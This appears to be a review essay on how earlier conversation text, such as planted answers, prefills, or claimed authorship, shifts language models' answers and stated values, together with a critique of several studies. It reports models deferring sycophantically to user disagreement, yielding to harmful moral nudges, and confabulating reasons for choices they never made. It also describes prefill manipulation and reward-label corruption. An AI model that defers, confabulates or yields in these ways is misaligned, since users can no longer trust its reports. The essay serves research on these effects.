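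In the most informative control, the prompt said that the first answer came from another language model of similar size and unknown accuracy, rather than from Gemma itself. Gemma changed this answer in 31.3% of trials when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible, so the bias had disappeared.

Sound reasoning would produce the reverse. Another model's answer is weak evidence about a latitude, while a model's own earlier answer gives it no information it couldn't work out again. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency. The control does show that attribution matters, but the new prompt changed more than the name. It also described the first answer's accuracy as unknown and invited Gemma to change "the original answer of LLM 1" rather than its own. A closer comparison would have warned Gemma that its own accuracy was unknown too.

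### Why this doesn't contradict the essay experiments

In the PNAS exchange over GPT-4o, Cummins and colleagues showed that essays moved the model's ratings of Putin even when the user supplied them. That can look like the opposite result, since authorship seemed unnecessary there and decisive here. But the two designs measure different contrasts. If $S$ is the outcome with a text in the window and $N$ the outcome without it, then

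$$S_{\text{own}}-N=(S_{\text{other}}-N)+(S_{\text{own}}-S_{\text{other}})$$

The first bracket is the content effect and the second is the ownership effect. Gemma changed its answer 19.4 points less often when it saw its own answer and 1.9 points more often when it saw another model's, though the 1.9-point increase could be chance. The content effect is therefore about zero and the ownership effect about 21 points.

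A single-letter answer contains no argument, so it has little influence on the model once it is attributed to another author. An essay keeps its arguments whoever wrote it. Cummins and colleagues found that these arguments do influence the model, which leaves open whether having written the essay also has an effect.

The studies also differ in the source of the comparison answer. Kumaran and colleagues credited it to another AI, while Cummins and colleagues put it in the user's message. Since models tend to follow their users, an ownership effect measured against the user would probably be smaller than 21 points.

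### Other models, and the trouble with "xx"

Three other models also stuck to their answers more when they could see them. The last two columns give the average error in confidence without advice, where the correct value is zero.

| Model | Fewer changes when answer visible | Error, answer hidden | Error, answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 points | 0.001 | +0.210 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 points | −0.079 | +0.144 |
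| GPT-4o | 15.3 points | −0.154 | +0.136 |
| o1-preview | 24.5 points | not available | not available |

The researchers tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on only 150 questions per condition, and OpenAI doesn't expose the model's probabilities. They also tested a small DeepSeek model but didn't analyze its results further, because it changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it than when the adviser disagreed.

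The hidden condition was neutral for the smaller Gemma, as intended, but not for GPT-4o. Without any advice, GPT-4o's confidence fell by 0.154 when "xx" replaced its answer, and it changed 35.2% of its answers, compared with 0.7% when they were visible. The drop in confidence accounts for more than half of the gap between the visible and hidden conditions. A message that an answer "has been replaced by xx" may suggest that something was wrong with it. The safer estimate for GPT-4o is therefore the 0.136 rise in confidence from the first reading when its answer was visible. The authorship control gives some further evidence that the hidden condition was neutral for the smaller Gemma. If the placeholder itself had lowered the model's confidence, the model should also have changed answers credited to another AI more often when they were hidden, and it didn't.

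Kumaran and colleagues found the bias in four-option trivia questions as well as in questions about latitudes. A statistical model they fitted to the trivia answers closely predicted Gemma's behaviour on school mathematics problems. Kumaran, Fleming, Markeeva and their co-authors published the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, but the models in the table date from 2024 and early 2025.

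### Too easily talked out of it

The same models that cling to a visible answer also give way too readily when someone contradicts them. Showing this requires a standard for how far they ought to move, and Kumaran and colleagues used Bayes' rule. Suppose a model has confidence $p$ in its answer, and an adviser who is right with probability $q$ picks the other option. The model's confidence should become

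$$p'=\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q)+(1-p)q}$$

With $p$ = 0.8 and $q$ = 0.7, this is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 0.63, so the model should be less sure but keep its answer. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence on average 2.58 times as far as it should under Bayes' rule. At that rate, its confidence would fall from 0.8 to about 0.37, and it would switch. Supporting advice moved Gemma's confidence by almost the right amount, on average 1.095 times the ideal. Here, it should raise confidence to 0.90, and Gemma's would rise to 0.91.

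The confidence levels at which Gemma changed its mind show the over-reaction more directly. By Bayes' rule, a model should switch only if its confidence in its answer is lower than the adviser's accuracy.

| Adviser's accuracy | Should switch if confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question is no better than a coin flip, and the prompt stated that 50% accuracy was chance. Gemma still usually changed answers in which it had been 70% confident.

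Across all levels of accuracy, Gemma changed 85.0% of its answers after contrary advice when its original answer was hidden, and 39.2% when it was visible. Seeing its own answer made the model favor that answer, which countered its tendency to over-react to contrary advice. In the larger Gemma the two errors almost cancelled, and its confidence after contrary advice was only 0.007 too high on average when its answer was visible. Someone who tested only that condition would think the model weighed advice well. In GPT-4o the over-reaction was the stronger error. After contrary advice, it changed 83.8% of its answers when they were visible, nearly as many as when they were hidden (87.9%).

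Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human approval may make models too deferential. They add that simple flattery doesn't explain the results well, because a flattering model should overweight agreement as much as disagreement, and these models didn't.

### When the dispute is about health

In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) contradicted models on questions that leave more room for opinion. GPT-4o, Grok-3, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5 9B rated their agreement with 12 health claims on a seven-point scale. Four claims were plainly false, for example that 5G signals break the hydrogen bonds in DNA. Four exaggerated a real effect, and four stated a reasonable point in absolute terms, for example that walking 10,000 steps a day has no benefit over 7,500.

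Each model then saw its own rating and reasons again, followed by a claim that contradicted them. The model had written this claim, but in the prompt Qi and Lerman credited it to one of four sources, from an anonymous Reddit user (level 1) to the World Health Organization (level 4). They also cited one of four levels of evidence, from a pilot study of 24 people to a randomized trial of 8,200. They divided the model's shift towards the opposing claim by the product of the source and evidence levels, and called the result trust elasticity.

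| Model | Plainly false claims | Exaggerated claims | Absolute claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Grok-3 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.73 |

No model consistently hardened its position when challenged. On average, all four moved towards the opposing claim in every category, and the largest open-weight model moved more than the smallest. Comparisons between models are rough because each faced claims it had written itself.

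Qi and Lerman describe the models as immune to persuasion on the plainly false claims, but this result depends heavily on the division in their score. A four-point swing counts as 4 if a Reddit user citing a pilot study caused it, but as 0.25 if the World Health Organization citing a large trial did. A model could go from strongly rejecting a falsehood to mildly accepting it and still score close to zero. Their appendix reports that ratings of the false claims moved by one to two points when the source was the World Health Organization.

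These results also don't show over-reaction, since there is no benchmark for how far a model should move. Someone who trusts the World Health Organization and reads that it has found a causal link in a trial of 8,200 people ought to reconsider. The experiment also can't show whether commitment made the model firmer, because every prompt displayed the earlier stance as the model's own. Qi and Lerman also looked for internal signs of uncertainty associated with yielding. They found one in Qwen and a different one in Llama, but each accounted for less than 4% of the variation.

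### Sure of the answer, or ready to stand by it?

In everyday use, people learn how confident a model is by asking it. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested what these reports measure in eight models, several newer than those in the two-turn experiment. Each model first answered a question and rated its confidence, with no mention of a second stage. It was then shown its answer and chose whether to send that answer to a user or say "I don't know".

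Kumaran tested how well measures of a model's confidence separate answers the model would later send from those it would withhold, and right answers from wrong ones. Each score is how often a measure ranks a randomly chosen answer from one group above a randomly chosen answer from the other, so 0.5 is chance. Across 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt, stated confidence scored an average of 0.16 higher at separating sent from withheld answers than at separating right from wrong ones. Answer probabilities did about equally well at both.

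That gap could arise even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, as long as the model withheld answers whose confidence fell below some cut-off. To check this, Kumaran took four models answering without step-by-step reasoning and removed the part of their stated confidence that answer probabilities could predict. In the typical case, the remainder predicted which answers the model would send (0.64) but not which were correct (0.49).

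Answer probabilities are less useful in reasoning models, whose uncertainty is spread over a long chain of text rather than concentrated in the final answer letter. In four of seven comparisons on these models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than answer probabilities did. Even so, stated confidence still predicted whether the model would send an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

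This doesn't show that committing to an answer makes a model more confident, since the models rated their confidence before deciding. But in experiments that ask for confidence afterwards, a higher rating for the chosen option may reflect the model's readiness to stand by its choice, without any change in its estimate of how likely that choice is to be right.

### From facts to preferences

Judgments about people are closer to values than judgments about latitude are. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues had 19 models choose between two candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral traits assigned at random. In a second run, the model read about the candidates and the decision, then explained the neutral traits. GPT-4o scored each explanation from −5 (unfavourable) to +5 (favourable). Every model described the rejected candidate's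 neutral traits unfavourably, and most described the chosen candidate's favourably or close to neutrally.

Choosing may not cause all of that gap. A model tends to pick the candidate whose good traits it rates highest, and that good impression could also raise its ratings of the candidate's neutral traits, even if it never made a choice. The artifact that Chen and Risen found in human ratings arises in the same way.

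Zhuang and colleagues avoided the problem by changing "was chosen" to "was chosen by you". With the new wording, the average score for the chosen candidate rose from 2.3 to 3.5 and the score for the rejected one fell from −1.6 to −2.3, widening the gap from 3.9 to 5.8 points. Among 284 people who made the choice themselves, the gap was 4.3 points. The 1.9-point increase suggests that ownership affects a model's evaluations as well as its factual answers. However, the significance tests they describe compare the chosen and rejected candidates under each wording and do not test whether the gap grew.

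The same researchers adapted a memory test in which a model chooses between options and then has to say which option each feature belonged to. Most of the 17 models matched good features to the option they chose more accurately than to the one they rejected, even though the full list of features was still in the context window. Larger models usually showed less of this bias, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias.

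Training can also reduce the bias. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*, fine-tuned four models on 2,500 examples, some of which had them assess the same feature in both a chosen and a rejected option. In the memory test, GPT-4o's advantage for good features of the chosen option fell from 12 percentage points to 1.

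None of these experiments uses the free-choice procedure, and no published study seems to have applied it to a language model's own preferences. The nearest is a simulation by Matyas and colleagues, in which Gemma 2 played invented people in a version of Brehm's experiment. Each character rated three products from 1 to 8 and chose one of two to take home. When the model was given no script based on a psychological theory, the chosen product's rating rose by 0.20 points after a close choice and 0.02 after an easy one. The 0.20 rise could easily be chance, since there were 50 simulations per condition and the standard error was 0.14. Also, only the close-choice prompt described the character as deliberating over a dilemma.

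A proper test of a model's own preferences would need to control for the artifact in the human experiments, and comparing visible and hidden answers could do this. A model could rate a list of tasks, choose between two it had rated equally, and then rate them all again, once with the choice in its context window and once with that whole exchange deleted. Deleting the exchange would avoid the "xx" message. Both sets of ratings would follow the same choices, so any preference the choices revealed would cancel out when the two sets are compared.

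## What happens when a model is told it made a choice it never made?

Hiding a model's earlier choice doesn't remove the preference that led to it. Researchers can also give a model a false record of choosing the option it didn't prefer, much as Johansson and colleagues handed people a photograph of the face they had rejected. If the model then favours that option, its original preference can't be the reason.

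### Planted answers to moral dilemmas

Wang and Koch told eight models that they had given answers they never gave, using 78 moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a hospital short of beds must decide whether to treat a single young adult or a middle-aged parent of three first. Each model rated its preference from 1 (strongly prefer the young adult) to 7 (strongly prefer the parent), and the researchers recorded how likely it was to give each rating. They then picked a rating that the model might have given but that was not its most likely one, and asked the question afresh with one added line: "Note that your previous answer to this question was: 3." The model had to reply with a digit and a sentence or two of justification. Wang and Koch counted the planted rating as adopted if the model now gave it a higher probability than the rating that was originally most likely.

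In other runs, the line attributed the 3 to the user or to another AI assistant. Two more versions mentioned no earlier answer. One read "Consider position 3 on the scale and evaluate it carefully", and the other suggested that some people found position 3 reasonable. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model adopted the planted position.

| Model | Its own answer | User's answer | Another AI's answer | Instruction | Suggestion |
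|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91 | 44 | 17 | 76 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80 | 61 | 49 | 55 | 36 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 100 | 100 | 61 | 90 | 47 |
| Phi-4 | 18 | 18 | 10 | 97 | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 11 | 8 | 85 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20 | 14 | 10 | 53 | 9 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41 | 13 | 14 | 73 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19 | 12 | 7 | 54 | 6 |

Every model adopted a position more often when told the position was its own than when told it was another AI's, but this ownership effect ranged from 74 points in GPT-4o to 5 in GPT-5.4. Wang and Koch call the first three models older and the other five newer. When they compared the "previous answer" line directly with the instruction and the suggestion, the newer models adopted 12 to 42% of the positions attributed to them in that line.

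The models' age may not explain the difference. Wang and Koch group Phi-4 with the newer models in this experiment but with the older ones in another experiment in the same paper, and they acknowledge that their newer models are also mostly the more capable ones.

The newer models are not firmer in general, either. GPT-5.4 adopted 85% of the positions it was only told to consider, though the instruction contains no argument for them. Perhaps it treats the instruction as a hint about the answer the user wants. The newer models may also treat the claim about their past as unreliable. The added line is the only evidence of an earlier answer, since the conversation contains none, and a model that detects this has good reason to ignore the line.

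### The word "your"

Unlike a neutral line, the line about a previous answer opens with "Note that", which sounds like an instruction, and contains the word "your". Wang and Koch removed each in turn, using 20 of the dilemmas and four models.

Qwen-3.7-Max adopted 33% of planted positions when the line included both "Note that" and "your", 36% with "your" alone and 10% with neither, so "your" accounts for the whole effect in this model. GPT-4o adopted 81% with both phrases, 24% with "your" alone, 13% with "Note that" alone and 11% with neither, so most of the effect required both. The wording made little difference in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini.

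Wang and Koch pooled the four models and found that removing only "Note that" made no significant difference, so they concluded that "your" is responsible for the effect. That conclusion does not fully fit GPT-4o, whose adoption rate fell by 56 points without "Note that". GPT-4o contributed only 31 trials to the condition with both phrases, compared with 120 for each of the other models, so its large drop had little influence on the pooled result.

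### Does a planted position survive an objection?

Whenever a model adopted a planted position, Wang and Koch then gave it an argument for its original favourite. Five of the models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, kept the planted position in 26% to 31% of these cases. Phi-4 kept it in 42%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 47% and Qwen-2.5 in 86%. Wang and Koch compare this to human commitment and think the model defends the planted position, which it did not originally prefer, because it committed to it a round earlier.

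The design doesn't support that reading. The follow-up was a separate conversation, so the model could not see its previous answer or justification. It saw the dilemma, the counter-argument and the same planted line: "Note that your previous answer to this question was: 3." A model with no commitment could favour position 3 again because the line influenced it again. This is especially likely because the analysis includes only cases where the model had already favoured the planted position once.

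Wang and Koch also report that once GPT-4o had adopted a position, it was almost equally likely to keep it whether the position had come from a false memory, an instruction or a suggestion. They infer that adopting a position and keeping it have separate causes. However, according to their main text, the follow-up repeated the planted line from each condition, while according to their appendix, it was identical in all conditions. If it was identical, one would expect the model to keep its positions at similar rates. A better test would keep the model's first reply in the context window and leave out the planted line.

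### Bad arguments with the model's name on them

Moral dilemmas have no agreed answer, so a model may have little reason to insist on its first rating. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested attribution on multiple-choice questions with known answers. The researchers told each of seven models to write an argument for a wrong option. In a new session, the model answered the question normally, and if it was right, they showed it the argument and asked again. Half the time they added a note saying that the model had written the argument in an earlier session.

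The note made all seven models abandon correct answers more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average. The rate rose from 64.3% to 83.0% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 23.4% to 30.4% for GPT-5.1, but by only about one point for Gemma-4-26B. Most of the changes happened without the note. For example, an anonymous argument alone made GPT-5.1 abandon almost a quarter of its correct answers.

The result supports an ownership effect in recent models, for facts as well as moral views. It doesn't show how much of the effect depends on the argument being the model's own, because the comparison was with an anonymous argument. Crediting the same text to another capable model might also have made it more persuasive. The note crediting the model itself was misleading, since the model had been told to write the argument and hadn't given it as its answer to the question. The model had also just answered correctly,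 so it faced two conflicting positions that were both presented as its own.

### When the real choice is still visible

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu had fifteen models compare 200 pairs of chatbot replies, choose the better reply in each pair and explain why. The next message contradicted the model's choice, which remained in the conversation. If a model had picked B, the message began "Great, so you preferred Response A" and asked what made A stronger. In a control condition, the message named the reply the model had really chosen.

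Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 detected 99 of 100 false claims. In the one it missed, it had called option A unhelpful and repetitive, but after the false claim it praised option A as clear and focused and criticised option B.

Wu then ran a version in which the first reply was only "A" or "B", without reasons. Acceptance of false claims rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, but six models still rejected nearly all of them, and one accepted fewer than before. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, and the paper's abstract describes a surge of this size as if it were the general result.

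Wu concludes that some models catch the error by checking the claim against their earlier reasoning, while others reread the two replies. But DeepSeek-R1 could still read the label, so it may have accepted the claim to comply with the request, not because it missed the error. A model may take a request to explain why A is better as an instruction to argue for A, and if it has written nothing against A, it can do so without contradicting itself at length. The experiment measures what models will go along with. Because Wu didn't ask them afterwards which reply they preferred, it can't show whether DeepSeek-R1 noticed the error or whether any model's stated preferences changed.

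Models also accepted more false claims when their original preference was "weak". Wu counted a preference as weak if the model had picked the reply that human annotators rejected, regardless of how confident the model was. In those cases, the model was falsely told it had chosen the reply that annotators preferred, so some models may have switched because that reply was better.

### Disagreement works better than a false memory

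In a third condition, the model was told the truth about its choice, but also that the user thought the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median acceptance rate was 91.4% across thirteen models; a coding error spoiled the condition for the other two. Models that firmly corrected a false statement about their past gave up the same preference once a user disagreed.

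Wang and Koch seem to have found the opposite, since no model in their experiment followed the user's answer more often than its own supposed answer. But the user in their experiment only held a position, while the user in Wu's objected and asked the model to think again. Also, nothing in the dilemma prompts contradicted the planted answer, whereas Wu's models could look up what they had chosen. A false history therefore seems to influence a model most when the context window contains no record of its real choice.

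### People who judge for a living

Wu is interested in pairs of replies because companies use them to train chat models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators choose the better of two replies, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chat model learns to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Wu wanted to know whether annotators would notice a false record of their choices and, if they didn't, whether language models could replace them.

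Fifty people from the recruitment site Prolific each chose the better reply in 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the reply they had rejected under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of them objected to none.

The participants' reasons make this look less like blindness. Only 42 of the 200 explanations (21%) drew on the swapped text. Another 69 (34.5%) described the reply the person had actually chosen, even though it was no longer on the screen, and 71 were too vague to trace to either. Many of the choices may also have been close to random. Participants agreed with the dataset's labels 56.1% of the time, and chance would give 50%.

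Wu argues that such unreliable judgments corrupt the data that reward models learn from. But the experiment introduced no wrong labels, because the swap came after the annotator had clicked and ordinary annotation records only the click. Earlier experiments with faces and moral opinions had already shown that people will defend a choice they didn't make. This experiment extends that finding to text they have no stake in.

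### How wrong labels affect a reward model

To see what corrupted labels would do, Wu reversed a share of the labels in a public set of 160,800 pairs and trained reward models on the result. A reward model gives each reply a score $r$, and training treats the probability that people prefer reply $w$ to reply $l$ as

$$P(w \text{ preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)}}$$

The margin is the difference $r_w-r_l$. Wu halved the average margin of a model with 86 million parameters by reversing about 16% of the labels, and that of a model with 2 billion by reversing about 33%. Wu describes this as damage that the usual quality check does not reveal. That check, the share of pairs in which the preferred reply scores higher, hardly changed. For the smaller model, it fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

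Part of the pattern is simple arithmetic. If people prefer $w$ with probability $p$ and a random share $s$ of labels is reversed, the data will show a preference for $w$ with probability

$$p'=(1-s)p+s(1-p)$$

If $p$ is 0.9 for a pair of replies, the margin is 2.2. Reversing 20% of labels gives a $p'$ of 0.74 and cuts the margin to about 1.0. The model still ranks the better reply first, so a smaller margin is not in itself a sign of bad judgment.

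Changed rankings are a better sign of the damage. With 10% of labels reversed, the small model ranked about 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained on clean labels, and with 30% reversed it ranked about 20% differently. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the narrowest margins, 40% of the rankings changed, compared with 23% for the 30% with the widest margins. If false records of a choice ever reached the training data, they would most likely involve close calls.

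Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies to each of 200 prompts. With clean labels, the selected replies scored 0.335 points higher than a random reply. With half the labels reversed, the gain disappeared, although the reward model's own scores kept rising as it had more replies to choose from. Both results with reversed labels were almost inevitable, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information, and the highest of 64 scores will be higher than the highest of two even if the scores are meaningless. The clean reward model also served as the judge, so the 0.335-point gain was measured by the same model that selected the replies. A full training run with partly corrupted labels would be more informative, and Wu leaves this to future work.

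### Can a model tell what it wrote?

A planted record might fail because a model recognises that it isn't genuine. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* using everyday preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in all seven paraphrases. They then inserted text favouring the other option into the model's reasoning, the start of its reply or a complete earlier turn. After an inserted turn favouring blockbusters, for example, the user replied "Got it" and asked for one final answer.

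The researchers checked whether the model's final answer departed from the inserted text. They also asked it whether all the earlier text was its own. When the insertion was a complete earlier turn, Claude Opus 4.5 departed from it about a third of the time but denied writing it only about 9% of the time. With inserted reasoning, the figures were 49% and 35%. The model never denied writing text that it had written.

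Opus 4.5 switched to the answer in a planted turn about two-thirds of the time, on questions it had otherwise answered the same way seven times out of seven. Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted only 19% of the planted answers in the moral dilemmas. The comparison is loose because the models and subjects differ, but a complete turn in the assistant's place, which also contains reasons, may be more convincing than a sentence about a previous answer. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues didn't present the same text as another author's, so we don't know how much of the shift came from presenting it as the model's own.

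Whether a model returned to its usual preference was almost unrelated to whether it recognised the inserted text as foreign (a correlation of 0.08 across models and types of insertion). When the researchers had another model rewrite the inserted reasoning in its own style, Anthropic's models disowned it more often but were hardly more likely to resist it. Resistance depended on whether the text went against the model's preference. A model's usual preferences can therefore shift its answer back even if the model makes no judgment about who wrote the text.

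Detection also depends on how researchers test for it. With the most helpful prompt, Opus 4.5 identified 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. But when models only had to continue a conversation in which researchers had replaced one of their turns, they almost never mentioned the change, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

Some apparent self-recognition comes from superficial clues. In transcripts of programming tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini claimed authorship more often when the attempt succeeded. Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus 4.5 cited those tags as a reason for its verdict.

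### Odd words and familiar text

In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) altered the replies of 19 open-weight models as they were being written. Each time a model wrote "the", the software replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf" or "rowboat", and the model had to continue from there. The words that followed became less predictable in every model, so the change had affected the computation. Depending on the model, between 1% and 46% of replies included a remark that a word was out of place, but fewer than one in a thousand mentioned a substitution.

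Some of the replies that commented on the odd word gave a false explanation for it, as people do in choice blindness experiments. Gemma 3 27B described the word as its own attempt to be playful. Qwen2.5-72B apologised for writing "Rowboat" and explained what it had meant to say. Both models treated a word inserted into their turn as one they had written. The comparison with people is limited because most replies also became incoherent or fixated on the odd word, and the test covered only models small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

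Models may react to their own writing even when they can't report it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five chat models continue replies written by themselves and by one another. They measured how spread out each model's predictions were at every token, using the entropy

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. All five were most certain when continuing their own text. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and clearest in those with about 70 billion. It was also absent in a 70-billion-parameter model that had not yet received chat training.

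This need not involve a sense of authorship. G. and Lindsey trace part of the effect to an internal signal of how surprising the latest token is, and surprising tokens are rare in a model's own text. They also find that models use a different mechanism when asked directly whether they wrote a passage. An experiment on ownership can therefore go wrong in two ways. If the own and foreign texts differ, a model may respond to familiar phrasing instead of authorship. If only the label changes, the model may respond to a label that conflicts with its own predictions.

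### Choices that never existed

All these experiments replace or contradict a real preference. Researchers can also ask a model about a choice it never made. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options with the instruction "Secretly choose one of them. Do not reveal it. Respond only with DONE." The conversation continued with the word "DONE", and the user later asked which option the model had chosen.

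The models' answers were spread across all ten options. The models could not have been reporting a choice made earlier, because a model's computation before it picks each token depends only on its weights and the text so far, and the text up to the question was the same in every run. If one run answers 3 and another 7, the difference must have arisen when the model sampled its answer. The model may lean towards certain numbers, but that leaning is the same in every run.

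When the instructions instead included the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", the models assigned option 8 a probability of about 99.9%. In a third version, Shkolnikov let a model pick an option at random and left its answer in the conversation. Its later answers favoured that option in about 99% of cases. When asked why it had chosen the option, the model also gave a reason for whichever one the text contained, even though the choice had been random. When the instructions supplied both a choice and a reason, the model repeated that reason.

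This also affects how to interpret reports that a model's secret choices drift during a game. Shkolnikov found such drift when the model had only been told to choose, and essentially none when the text specified the choice. In the first case the model had no earlier choice to revise, so its drifting answers weren't changes of mind.

Users can run into the same problem. In the five guessing games described in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026), ChatGPT said each time that it had picked a number, but in four of them it made one up when asked to reveal it. The proposed remedy is to store the number outside the model. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) similarly argues for giving models a private working memory. Its test copies a game at one point and asks about a different candidate word in each copy, to check whether the model is sticking to one word.

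### What a commitment is for a model

For a language model, a commitment is mostly a record in the text. When a person silently picks a number, something changes in their head that they could be held to, but this doesn't happen when a model writes only "DONE". Once an option is in the conversation, the model treats it as settled, whether it came from the model's preference, chance or a researcher. This is why planted answers can influence a model, and why Kumaran and colleagues could remove a model's tendency to stick with an answer by hiding the answer or crediting it to another model.

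The record is only one influence on a model's answer. Opus 4.5 went against a planted turn about a third of the time because its weights favoured the other option, and most of Wu's models rejected a claim that their own words contradicted. A model can also decide what to write before writing it. G. and Lindsey found that chat models had largely fixed the topic of an open-ended reply before its first word, and became less certain when forced to start on a different topic. But this plan comes from the prompt and the weights, so the same prompt produces it again in a new conversation.

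Models that reason before they reply are a partial exception. Such a model could write "I'll take 8" in its reasoning and then answer "DONE", making a choice the user can't see. Whether it could report that choice a turn later would depend on whether the software had kept the reasoning in its context window.

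## Why would earlier text in a conversation move a model's stated values?

GPT-4o's ratings of Putin shifted even when it was told which side to write for or when the user supplied the essay, though they shifted further when it had a "free" choice of side. Gemma stuck to a single-letter answer only when the prompt attributed that answer to Gemma. Some shifts therefore need neither choice nor authorship, but others seem to depend on one of them, so there may be several causes. Five explanations are plausible, and they make different predictions.

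| Explanation | Does it matter who wrote the text? | Does free choice matter? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model continues the tone of earlier text | No | No | A shift that depends on the name attached to identical text |
| The model infers what sort of speaker is talking | Yes | Yes | The same shift when the text reveals nothing about the speaker |
| The model imitates human consistency | Yes | Yes, if it follows the textbooks | No shift in situations where people in its training text would show one |
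| Later training rewarded consistency | Yes | Not necessarily | An equally large shift before that training |
| The model reacts arbitrarily to wording | Only as a change of wording | Only as a change of wording | The same effect across many paraphrases |

### Tone, wording and deference

A language model learns to continue text, and text that begins by praising someone usually goes on praising them. That would explain why an essay shifts the model's stated values, whether the model was ordered to write it or the user wrote it. Lehr points out in the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025) that it doesn't explain the larger shift after a "free" choice. It also can't explain Gemma's behaviour, because a single letter has no tone to continue.

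The choice effect could also be one of the arbitrary reactions to wording that Cummins and colleagues mentioned. This explanation is hard to refute because it allows a given phrase to shift the answer in either direction. But if researchers offered and withheld choice in dozens of different ways, an arbitrary effect should vary in direction and average out to roughly zero. Researchers also need to vary the answer format. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses 20 moral dilemmas to separate a model's stance from its leaning towards a particular word or answer position. An essay experiment could similarly reverse the scale in half its runs, so that a high number meant disapproval.

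The model may also be trying to please a user who seems to like Putin, as Lehr and colleagues suggested for ordered essays. Models do seem to defer in this way on moral questions. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) compares nudges towards the right answer with nudges towards the wrong one, using a score where 1 means both work equally well. The score was 1.58 for factual questions but only 1.04 for moral ones. It was still near 1 (0.94) on moral questions where at least seven of the nine models had originally agreed, so uncertainty about the answer doesn't explain the result. Reasoning made GPT-4o more likely to give way to harmful moral nudges from an authority, which it did 10% of the time at baseline, 32% when it reasoned in a sentence or two and 56% when it could reason at length.

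### What an essay reveals about its writer

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this is right, earlier text in a conversation is evidence about the character, and the model's next answer is what such a character would probably say.

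The following numbers are invented to show how this could produce a choice effect. Suppose a model starts with even odds that the speaker favours a policy, and then reads an essay by that speaker in favour of it. If someone ordered the essay, nearly everyone would have written it, say 95% of supporters and 90% of opponents. If the speaker could choose, perhaps 80% of supporters would have written it but only 30% of opponents. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the speaker is a supporter becomes

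$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+0.90}=0.51 \quad\text{(ordered)} \qquad \frac{0.80}{0.80+0.30}=0.73 \quad\text{(chosen)}$$

The same essay moves the probability by 1 point in one case and 23 in the other. Bem's observers made the same inference about the man paid $1, and it requires no discomfort. A model that had learned how people behave could make it without any attitude of its own to protect.

Ordered essays moved GPT-4o's ratings about three-quarters as far as "chosen" ones, but in this calculation they move the probability that the writer is a supporter only about 6% as far. If ratings rise in proportion to this probability, an ordered essay would have to raise it to 67%. With 95% of supporters still obeying the order, only about 47% of opponents could obey it, which is a strange assumption about an assistant that writes most of what people ask for. Speaker inference can therefore explain the choice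 effect but not, by itself, the large shift under orders. Either the essay's tone and arguments cause the rest of that shift, or the model gives the order too little weight and treats the essay like most praise in its training text, whose writers usually meant it.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested whether models combine evidence in this way. They gave small chat models up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered as a particular character would, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They then asked whether a new statement was something the model would say. Writing $c$ for the character, $c'$ for everything else and $x$ for the earlier exchanges, their theory is

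$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)}=\log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')}+\log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}$$

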